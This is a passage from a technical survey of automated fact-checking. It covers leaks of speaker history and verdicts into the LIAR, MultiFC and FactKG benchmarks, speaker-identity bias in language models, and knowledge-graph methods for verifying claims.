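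Speaker2Credit adds the count of "true" ratings missing from LIAR's speaker histories, but it may also make the leak worse. According to Kirilin and Strube's documentation, they built it from PolitiFact's public data and LIAR, and a user looks up one set of counts for each speaker. They describe no step that removes the claim being judged. If that claim is still counted, the history of a speaker with only one rating now reveals the verdict, whichever of the six labels it is.

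### Adding the fact-checker's reasons

PolitiFact publishes an article explaining each verdict, which made it possible to compare speaker information with evidence on the same claims. *Where Is Your Evidence* (Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan, 2018) used these articles to create LIAR-PLUS. A program extracted the justification from each article, usually from the summary at the end, and removed the sentence that gave the verdict. Adding the justification improved accuracy for both simple classifiers and neural networks, with either two or six labels.

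Removing the verdict was necessary because an article can end with the rating, as the one on Trump's claim does with "pants on fire". The remaining text can still make the answer obvious. Just before the rating, the journalist writes that 42 times is a lot more than "never". A classifier given this text has to recognise a conclusion the journalist has already reached, and no such text exists when a new claim first needs checking. The justification is therefore a temporal leak, but it is useful for finding out how much a classifier could gain from good evidence.

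Karimi and colleagues also added PolitiFact's reports to LIAR in 2018. Oshikawa and colleagues report a 4% gain in accuracy from this, much less than the 13 points that Long and colleagues got from speaker history. The comparison is rough because the models differ. But an explanation of what is wrong with a statement should help more than a tally of the speaker's other statements, so the larger gain from history makes a leak in the history more likely.

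### Knowing who is speaking

Readers may need a speaker's name to understand a claim as well as to look up the speaker's record. They can't judge "I said no to these big bank bailouts" without knowing who "I" is. Pelrine and colleagues created LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 PolitiFact claims from late 2021 and 2022, and annotators marked 449 as impossible to judge from the text. In many such cases, the speaker's name is part of the claim, and leaving it out makes the task needlessly harder.

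Other LIAR entries, such as "On banning earmarks", contain no claim. This one probably comes from PolitiFact's separate ratings of whether politicians have changed their positions, which Wang merged into the main labels. "Full flop" became "false", so a false label on such an entry means that the politician reversed their position.

*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) tested how adding the speaker's name or party to the prompt affects language models' accuracy. It used 3,547 LIAR claims by Republicans and Democrats, with only true and false labels. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67.7% with the text alone to 70.6% with the name and 69.6% with the party instead. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 62.3% with the name and 59.7% with the party.

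The speaker's name may have helped GPT-4 by clarifying what a claim meant or by helping it recall PolitiFact's article, since LIAR's claims are older than the model's training data. It could also have led the model to judge by reputation. In this set, 62% of the Republicans' claims are false, compared with 44% of the Democrats'. A program that ignores the text of the claims and answers "false" for every Republican and "true" for every Democrat is right 59.4% of the time, about five points better than always answering "false".

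### Do language models judge the speaker?

Changing the speaker while keeping the claim the same isolates the effect of reputation better. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, did this by presenting claims from LIAR-PLUS as social media posts by invented people. They left out first-person claims, so the poster's identity had little effect on what a claim meant.

In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki gave seven commercial models 800 claims by posters who had either no fact-check history or two earlier posts rated false. The record of false posts made all seven models lean more towards judging a claim false. Six of them rated how likely each claim was to be false from 0 to 100, and their average ratings rose by 1.3 to 7.0 points. For the seventh, GPT-4o, they measured the probability of answering "false", which rose by enough to move a claim from 50% to about 75%.

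The speaker's record often had less effect on final verdicts. When the models had to answer "true" or "false", it barely changed the answers of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A shift of a few points on a 100-point scale changes the verdict only for claims near the dividing line, but it could still change the order of posts on a platform that ranks them by score.

AlDahoul and Zaki expected a poster's record to affect models' judgements and used this to check that their test worked. They mainly wanted to know whether a poster's job also had an effect, so they changed it from, say, accountant to line cook. None of the seven models judged claims more harshly when the poster had a lower-status job, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient. Among the open models they studied, lower-status posters were judged more harshly, by less than one percentage point, after one method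 of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Party labels also shifted some models' judgements of politically neutral claims, but the direction varied between models.

Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) found a much larger effect in *Unequal Verdicts*. They gave six language models LIAR claims with a neutral, male or female version of the speaker's job title. Depending on the model, the label differed among the three versions for 9.8% to 35.1% of the claims. Some of this may be random variation. When AlDahoul and Zaki sent the same prompts to Claude models twice, 3% to 4% of the verdicts changed. That is well below the lowest figure for job titles, though the experiments used different models and prompts.

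Naming a source also affects language models' judgements about things other than truth. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' evaluations of texts with no stated author and of the same texts attributed to a language model or a person of a given nationality, and finds systematic differences. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), language models played Spanish voters reading posts by party leaders. On a scale from −1 to +1, support for a post fell by 0.10 when it was attributed to Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 when it was attributed to Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party Vox. These scores measure agreement, and people can reasonably agree less with a proposal from someone they distrust, but the truth of a factual claim, such as whether income rose last year, does not depend on who makes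 it.

Fact-checking tests often give the model the speaker's name. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 language models with prompts that included the originator of each statement.

### The case for using a record, and its limits

A speaker's record is evidence of whether a new claim is true. If 70% of one politician's rated statements were false and 30% of another's, and fact-checkers keep choosing statements in the same way, the next statement they check from the first politician is more likely to be false. This can help them decide which claims to check first. If each politician has made 100 new claims and there is time to check only 100 of them, checking the first politician's claims would uncover about 70 false ones, compared with about 50 for a random selection from both.

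The record is much less useful for reaching a verdict, because it cannot separate a person's true statements from the false ones. Within one speaker's claims, its ROC-AUC is exactly 50. Oshikawa and colleagues print the LIAR entry for a claim by Rick Perry, a former governor of Texas, that a wall on the Mexican border would take years to build. His history shows 78 ratings of barely true or worse and 65 of half true or mostly true, which points towards "false", but PolitiFact rated the claim true. The record also looks worse than it was because the history omits the count of "true" ratings, and 14 of them would have been enough to put the favourable ratings in the majority.

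One might reply that a good system would combine the record with evidence. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do this:

odds of false after the evidence = odds of false before × (probability of the evidence if false / probability of the evidence if true).

Suppose a search turns up evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true. For the politician with a 70% record of falsehood, the odds that the claim is false fall from 7:3 to 7:60, or a probability of about 10%. For the one with a 30% record, the probability is about 2%. Both claims should get the verdict "true" despite the speakers' different records. The record changes verdicts mainly when the evidence is weak, and in those cases "not enough information" is usually the more honest answer.

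The probabilities can also mislead because fact-checkers don't choose statements at random. Pelrine and colleagues point out that a speaker may get a bad record from a few controversial falsehoods while nobody rates their many uncontroversial true statements. If a politician makes 1,000 factual statements, 50 of them false, and journalists check 40 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones, 67% of the checked statements will be false, compared with 5% of all the statements. This record would still improve a classifier's results on test statements chosen in the same way, but the classifier would wrongly flag many true statements if it were applied to everything the politician says. Using records to decide what to check can make the problem worse, because people with bad records get more scrutiny and therefore more bad ratings.

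New speakers and newly created accounts have no record. LIAR lists the speaker of some anonymous claims as "Facebook posts", which gives many unrelated people a single shared history. A model could use party or occupation instead, but its predictions about a person's claims would then depend on what others in the same group have said.

AlDahoul and Zaki describe doubting a claim because of who makes it as a form of testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. A person's own record is a better reason for doubt than their job or party, since it at least concerns something they did. But LIAR cannot show whether Republicans' higher share of false ratings reflects how often they say false things or which of their statements PolitiFact chose to check. A classifier trained on it would still rate a first-time Republican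 candidate's claims as more likely to be false because of the candidate's party.

The objection is weaker when the record only affects the order of checking, because a true claim that gets checked early still gets the right verdict. However, falsehoods from people with good records may go unnoticed while they wait to be checked. Fact-checkers could limit this by setting aside part of their time for claims chosen at random, which would also give them a fairer estimate of how often each speaker is wrong.

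## Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph, unlike a speaker's record, holds facts about the things a claim mentions. Because many facts are missing, much of the research examines what can be inferred about an unrecorded link from the links around it.

### Scoring a claim by the path between its entities

In *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*, Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015) scored a claim by how closely its two entities were connected in a knowledge graph. They built the graph from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside many articles. The graph had 3 million entities and about 23 million links. They expected a true statement to have a direct link or a short path between its entities, and a false one to have neither.

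Counting the steps in a path is not enough, because very general entities such as "United States" or "male" connect huge numbers of people who have little to do with each other. The score therefore penalises a path for passing through entities with many links:

path score = 1 / (1 + Σ log k(v)).

The sum covers the intermediate entities v on the path, and k(v) is the number of links v has. The claim's score is the highest score of any path between its two entities. A direct link has no intermediate entities, so it scores 1.

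With natural logarithms, a path through one entity scores 1 / (1 + 2.30), or about 0.30, if the entity has 10 links, and 1 / (1 + 13.82), or about 0.07, if it has a million. A path through two entities with 10 links each scores about 0.18, so a longer path through obscure entities can score higher than a shorter one through a very general entity. The best path for "Barack Obama is a Muslim" ran through general entities such as Canada, and the claim got a low score.

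Ciampaglia and colleagues' method ignores the relation in the claim because it discards the links' labels and direction, keeping only whether two entities are connected. Michelle and Barack Obama have a direct link because they are married, so the claim that she was his vice president would get the highest possible score.

The researchers tested the method by pairing every subject in a group with every object, such as each country with each capital. They first removed the direct links that would have revealed which statements were true.

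| Statements | Number of pairs | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar-winning films and their directors | 3,481 | 95 |
| US presidents and their spouses | 289 | 98 |
| US states and their capitals | 2,304 | 100 |
| Countries and their capitals | 34,969 | 95 |

The article originally gave 61 for state capitals. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, changed it to 100 four months later.

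These scores are high partly because the false statements were easy to spot. Most were random mismatches such as "Rome is the capital of India". Every city in the test was a capital, so the program only had to find the country most closely connected to each city. It never had to reject "Milan is the capital of Italy", a mistake a person might make. If the graph links Milan to Italy for any reason, that claim scores 1.

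A second test used statements about people's degrees and institutions, taken from the text of Wikipedia articles and judged by five human raters. One concerned whether the writer Steve Tesich had graduated from Indiana University. The program's scores correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.17 for degrees and 0.09 for institutions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. Both correlations are weak, though too large to be chance in samples of 602 and 10,726 statements. The test also left out anyone with three or fewer links in the graph, for whom the method would have had even less information.

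The method did much better at telling Democrats from Republicans in the US Congress. A classifier given scores for how closely the graph connected each member to 819 ideologies predicted party membership with a ROC-AUC between 96 and 100, compared with 46 to 66 when it used direct links alone. Indirect paths clearly carry information, but a politician's party is closely tied to the ideologies associated with them, whereas a claim about where someone studied depends on one specific fact.

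### Taking the relation into account

Two years later, Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking*, brought the relation back. They measured how similar two relations are by comparing which other relations they tend to meet at the same entity, giving less weight to relations that turn up everywhere. The similarity, u, runs from 0 to 1. Their first method, Relational Knowledge Linker, looks for the single path with the highest value of

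1 / ( Σ log k(vᵢ) / uᵢ + 1 / u_last ).

Here uᵢ is the similarity between the claimed relation and the link leading to intermediate entity vᵢ, and u_last is the similarity between the claimed relation and the final link. An irrelevant link makes the penalty larger. For a direct link the sum is empty, so the score is u. The score for the claim that Michelle Obama was vice president would now be only the similarity between "spouse" and "vice president".

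Their second method, Knowledge Stream, combines several paths. It treats the graph as a network of pipes and measures how much can flow from one entity to the other. The capacity of a link is

capacity = u / (1 + log k(v)),

where v is the entity the link leads to. The algorithm finds the path with the lowest total penalty, sends as much through it as its narrowest link can carry, and repeats this until no path has spare capacity. Each path adds its flow multiplied by its path score, as Ciampaglia and colleagues defined it, to the claim's total. A path that carries 0.20 through one entity with 10 links adds 0.061, and a path that carries 0.05 through one with a million links adds only 0.003.

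One true claim was that Malcolm Gladwell wrote *David and Goliath*. The graph links the book to its predecessor, *What the Dog Saw*, which Gladwell also wrote, and this path carried a large flow. A path through the publisher that *David and Goliath* shares with another of his books carried less, because a publisher has many authors.

Shiralkar and colleagues compared these methods on eight test sets made for evaluation and six based on real-world data. PredPath, an older method, learns useful types of path from labelled examples. The last method in the table multiplies the two entities' link counts without checking whether any path connects them.

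| Method | Average ROC-AUC, constructed sets | Average ROC-AUC, real-world sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original path score | 89.8 | 86.7 |
| Relational Knowledge Linker | 94.5 | 91.6 |
| Knowledge Stream, all paths | 89.2 | 86.2 |
| Knowledge Stream, two paths | 96.1 | 84.7 |
| PredPath | 96.8 | 85.4 |
| Product of link counts | 53.6 | 71.8 |

Considering the relation helped, but adding more paths generally did not. Knowledge Stream with all its paths did slightly worse than the original path score. The version with two paths did better on the constructed sets, but the researchers chose two because it gave the best average on these same test sets. Statistical tests did not show that any method was clearly best overall.

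The product of link counts scored 91.5 on claims about people's degrees, the best of any method, compared with 62.3 for the original path score. The true claims probably name common degrees, such as a Bachelor of Science, which have many links in the graph. A program could therefore score well on this set by favouring common answers, much as a classifier can on FEVER by detecting "did not".

The paths also show what the methods measure. For claims about state capitals, the most common useful pattern ran from the state to a person who died there, and then to the city where that person died. Such a path shows that the city is in the state and that notable people have died in it, which is true of many cities that are not capitals.

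Shiralkar and colleagues also suggest using the paths to find background facts for a human checker, who can judge whether they are relevant. Knowledge Stream is slow, taking an average of 356 seconds per claim on a laptop, or about 240 claims a day.

### From links to sentences

All of these methods start from a claim that somebody has already turned into two entities and a relation. *FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of 108,674 claims written as sentences, each labelled supported or refuted according to DBpedia. Many are conversational, such as "Have you heard about Obama? He was president!" The claims fall into five types, illustrated here with examples about a cruise ship.

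| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| One-hop | AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft. |
| Conjunction | AIDA Cruise line operated the AIDAstella which was built by Meyer Werft. |
| Existence | Meyer Werft had a parent company. |
| Multi-hop | AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg. |
| Negation | AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg. |

A multi-hop claim leaves an entity unnamed, here the shipbuilder, so a program has to find a company that built the ship and is in Papenburg.

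Kim and colleagues compared models given only the claim with an adapted version of GEAR that also received evidence from the graph. In this system, one BERT model predicts which relations matter for a claim and another predicts how many links to follow. The system then follows those relations from the claim's entities, turns the resulting paths into text and gives them to a classifier together with the claim.

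| Claim type | BERT, claim only | GEAR, claim and graph |
|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 69.6% | 83.2% |
| Conjunction | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| Existence | 61.8% | 81.6% |
| Multi-hop | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| Negation | 63.6% | 79.4% |
| All claims | 65.2% | 77.7% |

Always choosing the more common label would score 51.4%. The graph added 12.5 points overall and nearly 20 points on existence claims, which contain little information of their own. It did not help on multi-hop claims, possibly because GEAR often retrieved the wrong paths when an entity was missing.

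BERT's score of 65.2% without evidence could come from the wording of the claims or from facts it learned from Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues attribute some of it to Wikipedia because BlueBERT, which they say was trained on biomedical text and not on Wikipedia, scored only 59.9%. But a later paper describes BlueBERT as a version of BERT with further biomedical training. If so, BlueBERT was also trained on the same Wikipedia text, and the comparison can't isolate what BERT learned from it.

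Better retrieval made a much bigger difference. In *Fact or Fiction?*, Opsahl (2024) replaced GEAR's trained retrieval models with simple rules and gave the results to an ordinary BERT classifier.

| Facts given to BERT | All claims | Multi-hop claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| Links between two entities named in the claim | 79.6% | 77.6% |
| The same, plus links whose relation appears in the claim | 80.3% | 77.0% |
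| Every link of every entity named in the claim | 93.5% | 80.3% |

The last rule retrieves a lot of irrelevant material, but BERT learned to ignore it. The rule also covers multi-hop claims like the one about Papenburg. AIDAstella's links include its builder, and Papenburg's links include the companies located there, so the retrieved facts contain both halves of the path.

The 24.5-point gain over the same classifier without evidence strongly supports using a graph on claims like these. However, FactKG's claims suit the method unusually well. Kim and colleagues made many of the false claims by replacing an entity with another of the same type, and required the replacement to be more than four links away from every entity in the original claim. This ensured that the new claims were false, and two reviewers both judged 99.4% of a sample of 1,000 to be refuted. But it also excluded most near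 misses, such as naming a different shipbuilder that had worked for the same cruise line. The benchmark therefore barely tests how a system handles false claims about two closely connected entities.

### A language model paired with a graph

Opsahl's classifier needed FactKG's list of the entities in each claim and tens of thousands of training examples. *ClaimPKG* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025) presents a system that starts from the text of the claim alone and relies mainly on language models.

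A small language model trained for this task first rewrites the claim as a rough graph. For "AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg", it would write one link from AIDAstella to an unknown entity and another from that entity to Papenburg. When the model writes an entity's name, the program allows only names in DBpedia, using a trie, a tree of all permitted names in which each branch is a possible next piece of text. The model produces five versions of the rough graph in case one misses something.

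The second stage searches the knowledge graph for links that match the claim. To identify the unknown company, the system lists everything connected to AIDAstella or Papenburg. It scores each candidate by adding up how similar its actual relations are to those in the claim. Suppose Meyer Werft has a similarity of 0.9 for building the ship and 0.8 for being located in Papenburg, while the ship's operator has 0.4 for its link to the ship and no link to Papenburg. Meyer Werft then scores 1.7 and the operator 0.4. The system keeps the best three links for each named entity. If the claim names two entities that have no direct link, the system uses the same method to look for an unknown entity that connects them.

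In the last stage, a large general-purpose model reads the claim and the retrieved links, writes a justification and gives the verdict. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 FactKG claims using Meta's Llama-70B as this model.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-70B with no graph | 69.1% |
| Full ClaimPKG | 84.6% |
| Without the restriction to names in DBpedia | 82.7% |
| Untrained large model writes the rough graph | 77.6% |
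| Without the search for unknown entities | 65.1% |

Without the search for unknown entities, the system did worse than the same language model with no graph. A model given incomplete evidence may reject a claim because of what is missing. Pham and colleagues examined 200 of the full system's errors and traced 57 to retrieval and 143 to the large model's reasoning about the evidence it was given.

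In September 2026, *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) described a stronger system, which reached 88.1% on FactKG using Qwen3-8B, a much smaller general-purpose model, without task-specific training. The system collects every link attached to the claim's entities and has the model select the relevant ones. The model then argues for and against the claim, scoring how well the evidence supports it and how well the evidence refutes it. If the two scores differ by at least 0.5, the model gives a verdict. Otherwise, the system adds the entities it has just found and searches again, for up to five rounds.

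One claim was that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where French is one of the languages. The first round found that he was born in Canada but found nothing about the country's languages, and the scores were 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against. The second round searched from Canada, found the link to French and changed the scores to 0.95 and 0.10. The paper reports a gap of 0.85, but its formula keeps the highest score for each side from any round, which would make the gap 0.95 minus 0.45, or 0.50, only just enough to stop.

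Accuracy fell to 63.2% when the model argued only one side, because it tended to overestimate the support for a claim. It fell to 70.1% with a single round of searching and to 72.2% when the model received every link unfiltered. Accuracy was 80.6% with a limit of three rounds, 88.1% with five and 88.0% with six. The five-round score is the paper's headline result, so Li and colleagues seem to have chosen that limit using the test claims. That weakens the evidence for their 1.3-point lead over PGR, an earlier system that has GPT-4o write a small program to search the graph.

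The instructions also tell the model to use its own knowledge if the retrieved facts are irrelevant. Some correct verdicts may therefore come from what the model learned in training, and the paper's comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B without the graph. The results table also omits Opsahl's BERT classifier, which is about 70 times smaller and scored five points higher. That classifier was trained on FactKG's training claims, though, so DARE could still be the better choice for claims that don't resemble them.

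Li and colleagues tested this on a second benchmark, Fact-FOLX-KG, whose claims involve counting, comparisons and words such as "every". DARE scored 79.3%, and a trained version of GEAR scored 72.5%. A BERT classifier scored 68.3% with the claim alone and 70.1% with evidence. Evidence raised BERT's accuracy from 78.5% to 92.3% on the claims without such logic but barely changed it on the counting claims. Matching a claim to a stored fact is evidently much easier to learn than reasoning over several facts.

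### A missing fact is not a false one

Every FactKG claim is either supported or refuted, so a system can treat a missing supporting link as a sign that the claim is false. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not in the database as false, whereas the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, illustrate the difference between the closed-world and open-world rules with a small database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". The closed-world answer is correct in this case, but the same rule would also give "no" for French citizenship, which she did hold. The open-world rule avoids that mistake, but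 a system that follows it strictly can never answer "no" just because a fact is missing.

How much a missing link means depends on the graph's recall, the share of true facts that it contains. The example database lists one of Curie's three citizenships, so its recall for them is one third. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the graph has recall r and contains no errors. If a claim's link is missing, the probability that the claim is nevertheless true is

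P(true | missing) = (1 − r) / (2 − r).

Suppose half the claims being checked are true and the knowledge graph contains no false links. If the graph has a recall of 90%, meaning it contains 90% of the true links, a claim whose link is missing has a 9% chance of being true, so the missing link is fairly good evidence against the claim. With a recall of 20%, the chance is 44%, and the missing link is almost no evidence against it.

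DBpedia's coverage of claims written for other purposes may be closer to the second case. Pham and colleagues tried ClaimPKG on HoVer, a set of claims based on Wikipedia articles. With Llama models, it found support for only 14.3% of the claims, and 70.7% of those verdicts were correct. Half of HoVer's test claims are true, so the system recognised only about a fifth of the true ones, assuming the claims it received had the same balance. Pham and colleagues counted only the "supported" verdicts, because a "refuted" verdict might just reflect a gap in DBpedia. On the claims it marked as supported, ClaimPKG did about four points better than the language model alone.

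Graphs also rarely contain negative facts. Razniewski and colleagues point out that most have no way to record that Stephen Hawking never won a Nobel Prize. Nobody could list everything that is false, but a graph could mark parts of its contents as complete. If a reliable source gives the number of physics laureates as 218, and the graph lists 218, anyone not on the list has not won the prize. Some relations limit the number of possible answers. A person has only one birthplace, so a recorded birth in Warsaw contradicts a claimed birth in Paris. A program must still know that Warsaw is in Poland, or it could wrongly reject a claim that the person was born in Poland.

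These measures let a system confidently refute some claims without assuming that the whole graph is complete. The system also needs a third verdict, "not enough information", for claims it can neither support nor refute, and FactKG cannot test whether it uses that verdict correctly.

### Claims that do not fit the graph

Knowledge graphs tend to lack information that is awkward to store as links. Ciampaglia and colleagues discarded all dates and measurements, as did Shiralkar and colleagues, so their graphs could record that a politician belonged to a party but not when the politician joined. Newer graphs include dates, but a program must still use them to check claims that were true only for a time, such as the one about Halep and Wimbledon.

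Quotations and causal claims are even harder to check. A graph might record that George Osborne was finance minister, but it is unlikely to include the words of a speech or show whether his policies caused incomes to rise. Reducing such a claim to "Osborne, affected, incomes" would remove most of what needs checking. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that many path-based methods assume that each input is a single fact and that both its entities are already in the graph. Free-form answers from language models often meet neither condition.

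Claims about recent events can't be checked against a knowledge graph until someone updates it. FactKG uses the October 2015 version of DBpedia, which was more than seven years old when the benchmark appeared. *Automated assessment of biological database assertions using the scientific literature* also objects that each specialist field needs its own graph and that experts generally have to keep it current. The delay in updating matters most for news, because a false story about an event may spread before anyone adds the event to the graph.

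Even when the graph has the answer, linking a name in the claim to the wrong entity can lead to a wrong verdict. If a program checking "Beckham played for Manchester United" links "Beckham" to Odell Beckham Jr. instead of David Beckham, it will find no support for the claim, even if every later step works correctly. A linker that is right 95% of the time for each entity would get all the entities right in only about 86% of claims that mention three, if its errors are independent.

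Published scores can hide this problem. Kim and colleagues supply the correct entities with each claim, so the results for GEAR and Opsahl's classifier don't measure entity linking. ClaimPKG does its own linking and reports 100% "entity correctness", but this measures only whether the name exists in DBpedia, so a wrong link to Odell Beckham Jr. would still count as correct.

The graph can also be wrong. *AgentKGV* (2026) argues that methods relying only on a graph's structure cannot detect certain errors made while building it, because the graph contains nothing else relevant to them. Its system checks a graph's facts against retrieved documents and rewrites the search query when the first attempt fails because the documents word a fact differently.

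### Combining graphs with text

When an existing knowledge graph covers too little, one option is to build a small graph from documents about the claim. *GraphCheck* (2025) extracts links between entities from both a source document and the claim, encodes them with a graph neural network, and gives the result to a language model along with the original text. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) breaks the claim into links and checks them one at a time against a graph of the evidence, filling in unknown entities along the way. It counts the claim as supported only if every link passes its check.

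This removes the dependence on what DBpedia's contributors recorded, and a document published today can supply facts about today's events. But the program now has to extract the facts correctly. Razniewski and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best extraction models found 75% of the facts in a standard test. At that rate, if misses were independent, the graph would contain both facts behind a two-fact claim only 56% of the time. GraphCheck reduces this risk by keeping the full text. A system that labels each link only "true" or "false" also brings back the closed-world problem, since it may mark a link false just because the document doesn't mention it.

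Another option is to keep the large graph and search the web when the graph doesn't hold enough evidence. Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026) criticise FactKG and ClaimPKG in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* for assuming that the evidence must be in the graph. Their system retrieves links from a public graph such as DBpedia or Wikidata. A language model then decides whether these are enough for a verdict. If they aren't, it can follow the graph one step further or search the web. The system filters the web pages for relevance and consistency, converts the useful passages into links and adds them to the evidence from the graph.

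Gong and colleagues tested this on claims from Wikipedia and fact-checking websites and on summaries of articles. They report that it beat several leading methods by more than five points in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label so that common labels don't dominate. These methods included systems based on text, graphs and web searches. The comparison was between whole systems, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the graph alone. The web search, the model's choice of when to search and the tuning of its instructions could all have contributed. The web search also lets the system check claims that no graph covers, but the system then has to decide which pages to trust.

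## Does a model given evidence use it? Tests on Snopes and PolitiFact claims

A system may become more accurate when it receives search results only because it has learned which features of those results tend to go with true or false claims, without comparing the results with the claim.

Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019) built *MultiFC*, a dataset that made it possible to test whether models use the evidence they are given. They collected 34,918 claims and their verdicts from 26 English-language fact-checking websites, searched Google for the text of each claim, and saved the ten highest-ranked results. Their models received the snippets, the short excerpts that Google displays under each result.

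A model given only the claims had an average macro F1 of 0.253 across the websites. Adding the snippets raised this to 0.441 when the model learned how much weight to give each one. A simpler model that averaged all ten snippets scored 0.248. The best model, which also received details such as the speaker, had a perfect score on five of the smaller websites, where the claims often revealed the verdict, but scored 0.276 on PolitiFact.

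### Predicting a verdict without the claim

Hansen and colleagues used MultiFC to test whether evidence-aware models need the claim. They took 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, each with up to ten snippets, excluding any that came from the website that had checked the claim. They trained three types of model: a random forest, which combines many decision trees based on word counts; an LSTM with GloVe embeddings; and BERT. They trained each type on the claims alone, on the evidence alone, and on both.

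An evidence-only model ought to do badly. Searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same pages, and a model that sees only those pages must give both claims the same verdict. The table shows the macro F1 scores.

| Test claims | Model | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| PolitiFact | LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
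| PolitiFact | BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| Snopes | Random forest | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| Snopes | LSTM | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Snopes | BERT | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

Models scored higher with only the evidence than with only the claim in every test. Adding the claim to the evidence raised the score only for the random forest on PolitiFact, by 0.005, and lowered BERT's score on the same dataset by 0.067. Earlier improvements from adding evidence to claims therefore do not prove that the models were comparing the two.

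Measured by accuracy, however, all three types of model did best on Snopes when given both the claim and the evidence. BERT, for example, was right 55.6% of the time with both and 53.1% with the evidence alone. But this is a weak exception, because always answering "false" would be right about 64% of the time.

Hansen and colleagues also tested the models trained on PolitiFact on Snopes claims, and those trained on Snopes on PolitiFact claims. In five of the six comparisons, models given both the claim and the evidence had a lower macro F1 than models given either one alone. Evidence alone beat the claim alone in only three, so some of what the models had learned from the evidence snippets applied only to the website they were trained on.

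BERT's low score with both inputs may be due more to how this particular model was trained than to any harm from seeing the claim. When Hansen and colleagues removed its snippets one by one, its score barely changed, so it must have relied mainly on the claim. The random forest and the LSTM got much worse without their snippets.

An evidence-only model's input may also include the claim itself, because Google chooses snippets that match the search terms, and these often repeat the claim. If a snippet also calls the claim a hoax, the input includes a verdict too.

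### Does the style of the evidence give the answer away?

Pages about false claims may be written differently, which could explain these results. Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) explored this in a follow-up study, also called *Automatic Fake News Detection*. They point out that reputable-looking pages can still be irrelevant as evidence. For example, a search for the claim that all Canadians have eaten at least one bear returned such pages, but they had little bearing on whether it was true.

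Kelk and colleagues retrained BERT on the PolitiFact and Snopes claims after altering the text in several ways, including keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives. On Snopes, this filter raised the macro F1 with both claim and evidence from 0.295 to 0.340, which was 0.046 higher than with evidence alone. They concluded that the models had been relying on style and that filtering made them depend on the claim.

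However, the filter hardly affected the score for evidence alone, which fell from 0.298 to 0.294. If style had been the main signal in the Snopes evidence, removing it should have lowered that score much more. The 0.046 gap was also the largest among many combinations of filters, so chance may account for part of it. On PolitiFact, evidence alone stayed ahead with every method tested.

### Evidence from after the fact-check

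Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found a more direct explanation in the snippets, many of which contained the results of fact-checks. Removing the website that checked a claim doesn't prevent this, because other fact-checkers may have checked the same claim and other pages may repeat the verdict. One claim was that Google Earth had found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island, and its evidence included a snippet from the website Truth or Fiction calling the story a hoax. For a claim about the estate of the country singer Merle Haggard, a snippet from Pinterest mentioned "fake news reports".

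Such snippets are temporal leaks, since nobody could have found them when the claim first needed checking. A leak can also come from later events. On 5 April 2018, fact-checkers rejected a claim that Khloé Kardashian had given birth over Easter. She gave birth a week later, so a page about the birth contains information that did not exist when they made their decision.

To count the leaks, Glockner and colleagues wrote a program that flagged snippets that came from any of 19 fact-checking websites or contained words such as "hoax" and "rumor". It flagged at least one snippet for 11,267 of the 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, or nearly 70%. When they checked samples by hand, 97 of 100 flagged claims had leaked evidence, as did 32 of 100 unflagged claims. If those rates hold across all 16,244 claims, about 77% of them had leaked evidence.

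Apart from leaks, the search found little evidence against false claims. Of the same 100 unflagged claims, only 15 had a non-leaked snippet that refuted any part of the claim, and 10 of those also had leaked evidence. For 35 of the 100, the search returned misinformation that supported the claim.

Glockner and colleagues measured the effect of leaked snippets on 2,103 PolitiFact claims that had both leaked and non-leaked snippets. They gave a trained evidence-only BERT one kind of snippet at a time and compared it with a claim-only BERT.

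| Input | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Leaked snippets | 0.585 |
| Other snippets | 0.259 |
| Claim only | 0.295 |

Without the leaks, the evidence was less useful than the claim's wording. This comparison may somewhat understate the value of the other snippets, because the model's training data contained leaks. A model trained without leaks might have learned to use the other snippets better.

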